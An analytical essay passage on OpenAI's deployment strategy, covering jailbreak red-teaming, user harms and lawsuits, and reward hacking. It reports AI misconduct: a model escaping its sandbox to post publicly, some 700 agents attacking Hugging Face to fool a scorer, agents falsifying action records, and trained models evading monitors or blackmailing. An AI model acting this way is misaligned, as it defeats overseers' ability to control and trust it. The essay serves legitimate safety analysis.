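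Attackers can also automate much of the work. *The New York Times* watched AISI's red team use thousands of automated prompts to get an unnamed system to give instructions for making a lethal mixture. The Star republished the article as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems.

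OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and considered it significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which other AI models attacked Astra, read its answers and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in training, so the tests measured more than whether Astra had memorized their attacks. OpenAI also ran the tests without the separate classifiers that protect the public version.

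In the hardest form of the test, Astra passed only if it withstood every attack in a series. A model that resists 99.9% of independent attacks has only a 37% chance of resisting all 1,000 in a series of that length. This standard is realistic because attackers can keep the attack that works and ignore the others.

OpenAI now learns much of what it knows about jailbreaks from AI attackers and outside specialists. For one set of tests of its biological safeguards, it gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring systems. The public could not have run these tests. Real use still contributes, since Astra's other safety tests include difficult conversations based on how people use OpenAI's products. These check whether the model handles harmful requests safely and whether it refuses harmless ones.

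In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described using several layers of protection so that a failure in one need not lead to harm. The same month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, released a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

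Safeguards have improved, but the abilities they restrict have also become more dangerous. AISI announced in December that, with their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network was small, had no human defenders, and contained a configuration mistake that helped the models. The test doesn't measure what a jailbroken Astra could do to a real company. But a jailbreak that completely removed Astra's safeguards would give an attacker far more than the jailbreaks people were swapping on Reddit in 2023.

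## Whether the stakes were low

Researchers could treat the jailbreaks of 2023 as lessons partly because the stakes were low. The case for early use assumes the stakes were also low for the method's other failures. This was clearly true of some early systems, but it is much harder to believe of ChatGPT in 2025.

### What low stakes means

In Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts behaving badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Christiano wanted to simplify the alignment problem so that researchers could concentrate on finding a good training objective, not to defend releasing any system.

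He made the idea precise with a bound. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome, and let $k$ be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Over $T$ decisions, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system should be no more than about

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

or $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ per decision. With invented values of $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, and ignoring constant factors, the bound after 10,000 decisions is 1 per decision, which guarantees nothing. After a million decisions it is 0.1. The early mistakes have to be affordable for this to be any comfort, so $\rho k$, the damage possible before retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for certain simple training problems. For neural networks, Christiano had only informal reasons to expect something similar.

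The argument also assumes that the training objective accounts for the harm. A company that retrains its model every week can still make the model worse by rewarding the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-ups.

The definition suggests three tests for real systems: how severe one failure is, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people are exposed. Severity and reversibility both affect $\rho$. Exposure affects $k$, because a popular system makes more decisions before its developers can fix it.

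Suppose that each user of a chatbot has a one-in-ten-million chance per week of serious harm from some fault, and that the developer takes four weeks to notice and fix it. Over those four weeks, the same model would cause an expected 0.004 harms among 10,000 users, 40 among 100 million, and 320 among 800 million.

### From paid raters to the public

| Setting | A plausible bad failure | Could anyone undo it? | People exposed |
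|---|---|---|---|
| Research, 2017–2020 | Offensive or misleading text | Yes, by discarding the model | Mostly researchers and paid raters |
| Private API beta | Harmful text in a customer's app | Usually, though not once someone had acted on it | Developers and their users |
| ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | Dangerous advice that a user follows | The model's behaviour, yes; the result, not always | About 100 million a week by November 2023 |
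| ChatGPT, 2025 | A conversation that contributes to a death | No | About 800 million a week by October |

The research experiments pass all three tests easily. The worst incident was probably when a reversed sign trained GPT-2 overnight to write explicit text, and the researchers could discard that model in the morning. They couldn't withdraw the method once it was published, which is relevant to how fast the industry moved but not to whether the experiments hurt anyone.

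The API beta exposed people who hadn't agreed to test anything, because developers could show the model's text to their own customers. The stakes were probably low, because OpenAI reviewed those applications and could cut off a developer or replace the model. These controls mattered at least as much as the weakness of the models, since even a weak model can give bad medical advice.

ChatGPT removed most of those controls. Altman announced a million users within five days of the launch, and about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. OpenAI ran the service on its own computers, so it could still change the model for everyone at once. Meta couldn't do this with Llama 2-Chat, which it let people download in July 2023. In 2022 ChatGPT could only write text, and much of what people got out of it with jailbreaks was available elsewhere.

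But text alone can do harm. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai, another company's app. His widow blamed the chatbot. One report can't establish the cause, but it shows that people were already confiding in chatbots about matters of life and death. Most conversations in 2023 could fairly be called low-stakes, but not the worst ones.

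### Bing's alarming chatbot

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns each, which stopped most of this behaviour without retraining.

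The stakes were low by the three tests. The chatbot had no means of carrying out its threats, Microsoft found a crude fix within ten days, and the preview was still small compared with ChatGPT. No lasting harm to a user is publicly known, although nobody systematically followed up with users.

People dispute whether Microsoft's model had gone through RLHF. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing ran on GPT-4, and OpenAI used RLHF on the GPT-4 it released that month. But outside observers suspected that Microsoft had started from an earlier version and tuned it differently, partly because Bing's chatbot quarrelled with users, which ChatGPT rarely did. If they were right, the episode provides little evidence about how RLHF fails.

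It is still useful evidence about stakes, because it shows that alarming behaviour is a poor guide to harm. When a chatbot threatens people, it makes the news and its owner restrains it. But the behaviour at issue in many of the later lawsuits was warm and agreeable, and users often had little reason to complain about it.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had killed himself that April. They claimed wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The Raines allege that it later gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in them.

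OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blamed his improper use of the product and said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model can give the right advice many times and still do harm in other conversations. The chat logs cited in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check its account against them.

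Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it soon withdrew, so that update can't have been responsible, whatever part ChatGPT played.

Before Raine, in October 2024, two of the groups behind the later ChatGPT suits sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over a death. Many more cases against OpenAI followed Raine. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 California cases, including Raine, for joint handling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) noted that five of the eight cases in the original grouping request concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. In August, a judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

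State governments have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, described eight state suits filed on 14 October 2026, after one from Florida in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, reported that Oregon sued for $2 billion on 17 November.

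Some of the people allegedly harmed had not been using ChatGPT. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that survivors of a school shooting in February 2026 filed 30 suits alleging that the chatbot had helped and encouraged the attacker. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss similar claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them. If any of these claims are true, the number of users understates the number of people exposed.

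The allegations vary in strength. One man says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The growing number of lawsuits shows that many people believe ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives, but not how many of them are right.

### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had reported earlier that month, those rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

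These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. They have no comparison group, and among 800 million people many will be in crisis in any week, whatever software they use. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already ill, and it may have helped some of them. The estimate of 560,000 doesn't cover why people were using the chatbot or whether they got worse, although Windows Central described them as seeking mental health help from it.

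The lawsuits can't be used to measure the model's overall effect on users either. A court may be able to work out what happened in one set of conversations, but the plaintiffs aren't a random sample of users, and someone a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, or didn't use it at all. OpenAI is unusually well placed to compare versions, because it already gives different ones to different users when it tests updates.

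The estimates are much better evidence about exposure. Suppose a fault in the model's answers led one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people to attempt suicide. That would be 120 people a week, but the effect would be far too rare for a few hundred test conversations to reveal. An improvement that dissuaded the same share would prevent as many attempts. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning was the same in November 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, it amounted to about 150,000 people a week.

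### Using up the low-stakes period

ChatGPT's release is hard to defend on the grounds that the stakes were low, because the release led to mass adoption, which raised them. In a memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited OpenAI's figure of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, up more than 200 million from its March estimate. If the years of weak models and few users were a chance to learn safely, OpenAI shortened that period by launching a product that hundreds of millions of people came to rely on.

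This objection applies to the free chatbot and hardly at all to the research or the API beta. Even for the chatbot, it doesn't make the 2022 launch responsible for everything that followed. In their memorandum, the plaintiffs blame design choices including persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy, and OpenAI added memory well after the launch. OpenAI could have kept the chatbot free and open while making it less suited to companionship. Later product decisions may explain more of the harm's severity than the launch does, though the launch explains much of why so many people were exposed.

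A defender can reply that these harms, however terrible, were local, correctable and far less severe than the catastrophes the lessons were meant to prevent. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of a podcast on AI risk, Christiano described a world in which AI systems do nearly all the important thinking and run most of the militaries that matter. If those systems' goals turn out to differ from people's, people may be unable to take the work back. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT whenever it chose.

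Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could also correct the failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. On OpenAI's tests, the share of responses that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. But OpenAI wrote the rules and ran the tests. It also made its new mental health tests deliberately hard, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warned that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. The results therefore can't establish how much safer real conversations became.

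Correction was also slow. GPT-4o remained in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that a 31-year-old woman died the day before OpenAI removed the model. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned how she would come off her seizure medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI said it had since discontinued the model.

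In another case, 15-year-old Mathias Habib killed himself in April 2026, after the October 2025 improvements. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegations that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted nobody. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI's corrections were incomplete, but that wouldn't mean the problem can't be corrected.

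The reply is convincing about catastrophe, but low stakes sound reassuring by a different standard, which is whether mistakes can be corrected, and correcting a model doesn't undo a death. The description "local" has also been harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems.

Christiano himself warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because even where every big change is slow, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Harm spread thinly over hundreds of millions of private conversations is similarly hard to see, although people can understand each conversation. A company that relies on fixing problems as they appear needs a way to find such harm. OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in crisis almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

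Anyone who still calls the stakes low in 2025 must therefore mean low for civilisation. On that reading, a number of deaths could be accepted for the sake of learning, but the people at risk were users, some of them children, who had never agreed to this.

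## Whether lessons from weak models hold for stronger ones

If early deployment harmed some users, it matters whether its lessons also apply to later models. OpenAI expects many of them to, because it believes progress will be gradual. But watching a weak model cheat could teach someone to expect cheating from stronger models, how to detect it, or how to stop it. People can expect a failure for years without knowing how to prevent it, and since 2025 researchers' expectations have held up much better than their remedies.

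### The dispute over gradual progress

OpenAI doesn't claim that every lesson from weaker models applies to stronger ones. It says it looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable, and it would have little reason to do that if all methods kept working.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the company that making models available was still helping on balance, given proper precautions. But he objected to the assumption that progress would bring no abrupt changes. He didn't expect AI to go from useless to all-powerful overnight, but he expected precautions that had worked for older models to fail on some new ones, or not to fit the new dangers those models brought. He thought safety methods would probably stop working at about the same time as their failure became more dangerous.

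Steady improvement can produce this kind of change. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of such tasks. At 99% it completes about 60%, and at 99.9% about 95%. Two models that look similar on short tests can therefore behave very differently when left to work for hours.

The two sides also disagree about GPT-2. OpenAI now attributes its caution with GPT-2 to its old expectation of a sudden leap to AGI. Mowshowitz pointed out that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, before anyone knew what people would do with it. The model turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI found this out while it could still change course.

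Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, also disputed the company's account in March 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage argued that this was already iterative deployment and that none of it depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

If Brundage is right, a developer can believe in gradual progress and still hold a model back. Mowshowitz added that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

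### Failures that a better model could hide

A more serious objection is that some failures appear only in models that can conceal them. Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed the sandwiching experiments, made this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Human raters make mistakes, so a model that understands how its trainers judge it can sometimes score higher by looking good than by being honest. When the trainers catch it deceiving them and lower its score, they may teach it either to be honest or to deceive only when it won't get caught, and both lessons fit their data equally well.

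A weak model can't reliably hide its misbehavior, so correcting it seems to work. That success is little evidence that correction would work on a model that can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that many of the problems of very powerful systems won't appear in systems weak enough to be safe, and that developers won't get to learn from their first failure with a powerful one.

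A hypothetical example shows why concealment matters. Before testing a model, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is deceptive. If the tests would catch a deceptive model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model hides its deception well enough that the tests would catch it only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

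Some models should conceal their behaviour badly, falling between those that can't hide anything and those that hide everything. These are the ones worth studying, and they may include models released since 2025.

### Cheating by reasoning models

From 2024, developers began training models with much more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as coding problems. These "reasoning" models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, found that several of these models cheated (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

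METR has two collections of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and roughly 30% of its RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for example, it found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that. METR thought o3 might have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, or because those tasks were harder.

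Although the model gets no reward for its scores on METR's tests, METR calls the behaviour reward hacking because it probably began in training, where cheating earned a reward.

Researchers could explain older cases by the model's lack of understanding. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for producing a fast program followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time.

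METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR thought the scenario was contrived enough for the model to notice, so o3 might behave differently if the stakes were real.

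### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. A limited group of its staff then used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's evaluations hadn't caught.

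In one internal test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and submitted its results on GitHub. On another problem, it tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI paused the model, added safeguards and then gave staff limited access again.

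OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, so developers also need to monitor models in use. On the same day, its investigators linked other agents at the company to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the events back to May, when OpenAI was training new research models in environments where most agents weren't supposed to communicate or use the internet. Some found ways to do both, and left messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. OpenAI rebuilt that system in early July after it broke down, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then started a new round of cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July agents had set up another message board.

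OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

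The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

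OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check. The agents could have handed in their flags at the start and received full marks.

Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent meant to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and earned a high reward. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company called the attack an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals.

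### The expectation of cheating

Researchers had expected much of this. Gao and colleagues had already suggested that models might manipulate whatever scored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a METR study of models at four leading companies. The study found that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Mowshowitz wrote that the failures in OpenAI's July report, by both models and people, were not really unexpected.

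RLHF deserves only some of the credit for this. OpenAI illustrated its account of the Hugging Face attack with the boat race, which didn't involve human feedback. METR also thought its tests of o3 were probably closer to the environments where models train for high scores than to those where they learn from human ratings. The early human-feedback experiments added evidence that a human judge doesn't remove the problem. METR expected this to remain true, with models learning to convince a judge that an answer is good instead of doing what the user wanted.

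Some expectations even carry over with numbers attached. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when cheating takes over during training on coding problems. They defined its onset as

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\}$$

where $H_t$ is the share of a model's attempts at training step $t$ that cheat. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset in a model with 4 billion. They gave the simulator samples of the larger model's behaviour before training, but none from its training.

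Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates based on five real training runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, because runs with identical settings can turn out quite differently. Deng and colleagues also found that a model that cheats more before training doesn't necessarily reach onset sooner.

This is good evidence that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, but the conditions were favourable. The larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, it trained on problems from the same collection, and the researchers already knew which loopholes to look for. They couldn't have used the simulator to predict a kind of cheating that the small model never tried.

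The Hugging Face attack included behaviour of that sort. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began when models extended what they had learned in training that allowed agents to work together. The experiments of 2017–2022 could not have shown this, because those models worked alone. Developers had good reason to expect cheating, but much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise it.

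Expecting the failure also didn't ensure that anyone acted on it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and getting online. The leaders who dealt with the software breakdown in July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios covered these missed signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As with sycophancy in GPT-4o, some people at the company had seen the problem before decision-makers took it into account.

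### Detection

The main new way to detect cheating, reading a model's chain of thought, didn't come from the early systems. A summarizer trained on human feedback produced only a summary, whereas reasoning models write down much of what they are doing. METR built a classifier to find cheating in chains of thought, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. METR read the 15 that the classifier rated most suspicious and confirmed that the classifier had identified reasoning about cheating. METR also received ten others chosen at random, too few to show how much the classifier missed.

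METR (2025) later found that this kind of monitoring works better on complex reasoning. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. This is encouraging because elaborate schemes should be easier to detect than simple ones. But a stronger model may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

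METR's other methods were less reliable. On RE-Bench it looked for suspiciously high scores, which doesn't work on tasks where every success gets the same score. METR compared this search with an AI monitor on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitor found four cases of cheating and the search found three, with two cases in common. If each method missed cases independently of the other, the estimated total is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five they found together. The real total could be higher, since both methods would tend to miss subtle cheating.

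Chains of thought also revealed a lot about the Hugging Face attack, but only afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's first alert came three days later, when a security tool detected unusual account activity, and the company connected this activity to the break-in the next day. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company already used that system to protect customers but hadn't applied it where these models were running.

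The records are becoming less trustworthy. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, said in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were instead trying to fool the automated scorer. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a false record also misleads human readers.

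These models conceal things badly, so developers can still learn from them. Cotra's and Yudkowsky's arguments are about later models, and an incident in which the agents wrote down their plans doesn't show whether those models will do the same.

Cheating also makes it harder to know how capable a model is. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently assess its abilities. A developer that plans to stop before its models become dangerous needs reliable assessments of their abilities.

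### Remedies

OpenAI's fixes for its summarizers were better raters, clearer instructions and new comparisons. These don't help much when a program grades the work and the model has found a way to trick it. Developers can fix that loophole, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. But it also says some still slip through, especially as tasks become more complex and models more capable.

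Another option is to run a monitor during training and lower the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. METR warned that this could teach the model to cheat more subtly. It cited experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (March 2025), among others, as evidence that under strong pressure models learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping cheating.

In an invented example, a model cheats 100 times, 90 obviously and 10 subtly. The monitor catches 95% of the obvious cheating and 10% of the subtle cheating, so it raises about 86 alarms. After training with the penalty, the model no longer cheats obviously but cheats subtly 40 times, and the monitor raises four alarms. Alarms have fallen by 95%, but cheating has fallen by only 60%, and the remaining cheating is harder to find. METR suggested using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring, without punishing the model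 for what the monitor flags.

Researchers discovered another reason to repair the scoring only once they had more capable models. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave elsewhere, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their trainers' aims. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer associates cheating with breaking rules.

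In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect so that honest solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. These models also scored higher on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system. Inoculation prompting kept these scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

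Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance. Before the coding training, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work at first, as the model's answers favoured reward hacking even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, the model became more misaligned than those without any protection, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

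So two remedies that gave the model much the same message had opposite effects, and asking the model about its views didn't reveal which would work. Even inoculation prompting may be unreliable. Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also tried to replicate Anthropic's result, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

Other remedies have had more success, including the simple training data that Leike credited with making Claude behave better as an agent. OpenAI found that its long-running model was worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and that training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures it had seen, and models that did better on those tests behaved more safely in real use. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the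 misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses with models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them during ExploitGym.

The figures come from the developers, and none of these remedies has yet been tried on a model much stronger than the one it was made for. OpenAI and Anthropic also found most of the remedies by studying the models that had the problems. This supports learning from each system in turn, but it is weaker evidence that somebody needed to start with GPT-2 or GPT-3. OpenAI also didn't need customers to learn its July lessons, since the users were its own staff.

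Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was right to pause its long-running model, but he was wary of the fixes. He wrote that the approach can work if a company uses experience to find the underlying problem, but that if it keeps patching each new symptom, "you are sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI has since said that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Mowshowitz welcomed this but still doubted that treating misalignment as a practical engineering problem would be enough.

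### Models too small to learn from

Early models sometimes teach researchers little because a method doesn't work on them at all. After RLHF, Christiano wanted to move on to debate and *decomposition*, in which people and models split a hard question into easier parts. He had expected both to start working on Curie, a small GPT-3 model, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100.

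Outside researchers estimated that Curie had about 7 billion parameters. A hundred times that is about 700 billion, four times the size of the largest GPT-3 model. That would explain why most of the follow-up work went badly on GPT-3.

When a method fails on a small model, the method may be wrong or the model may be too weak for it, and researchers can't tell which until they try a bigger one. For example, if a small model argues badly in a debate, researchers learn almost nothing about whether debate will work. They learn more when a small model cheats, because that shows cheating is possible.

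This weakens the case for starting early, since a head start on better methods is worth less when the available models can't make much use of them. There were exceptions, such as OpenAI's model for finding flaws in summaries. An error of a factor of 100 might not have caused a long delay either, since the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was slightly larger and took about 15 months. But even Christiano, who knew the methods better than almost anyone, couldn't predict when they would begin to work.

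Researchers now try to reduce the harm from reward hacking with inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that it is allowed to cheat. This can only work on a model that understands what that permission means, so nobody could have tested it on the summarizers of 2019. The early experiments were therefore better suited to finding failures than to developing the remedies that stronger models would need.

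## Whether the same lessons could have come without products

Researchers found most of RLHF's failures before anyone could buy the model involved. The table lists early evidence of each failure and what developers later learned about it from customers or the public.

| Failure | Early evidence | What release added |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise while quality falls | OpenAI's summarizers, judged by paid raters, 2020 | Little |
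| Padded answers | The same summarizers | Examples from assistants, though OpenAI knew ChatGPT was wordy when it launched |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Anthropic's unreleased assistant, 2022 | Which harmless requests, and how often |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic's tests, December 2022 | The danger of training on users' own ratings, and the number of people seeking personal advice |
| Jailbreaks | Anthropic's staff and crowdworkers, 2022 | Months of shared effort, and prompts that worked on several companies' models |
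| Less creative writing | Customers of OpenAI's API, 2022 | The discovery itself |
| Getting round restrictions on long tasks | OpenAI's staff, 2026 | Nothing, because no customer had the model |

Only the complaint about creativity began with customers. For refusals, sycophancy and jailbreaks, releasing products mostly showed how common each failure was or what forms it took. Developers need that knowledge, but it justifies a release only if they couldn't have got it from a safer source.

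### What customers taught OpenAI

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) makes the strongest claim for learning from products. OpenAI had opened its API to developers in June 2020, and it wrote that deployment had taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

The main example was misuse. OpenAI's earlier research had focused on propaganda, so it designed its rules and detection systems to catch misleading political content. They also targeted malware written by Codex, its programming model. OpenAI then caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It hadn't anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer.

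OpenAI also learned from a pilot study of longer outputs that limiting how much text GPT-3 could produce at once had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It had set the limits because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

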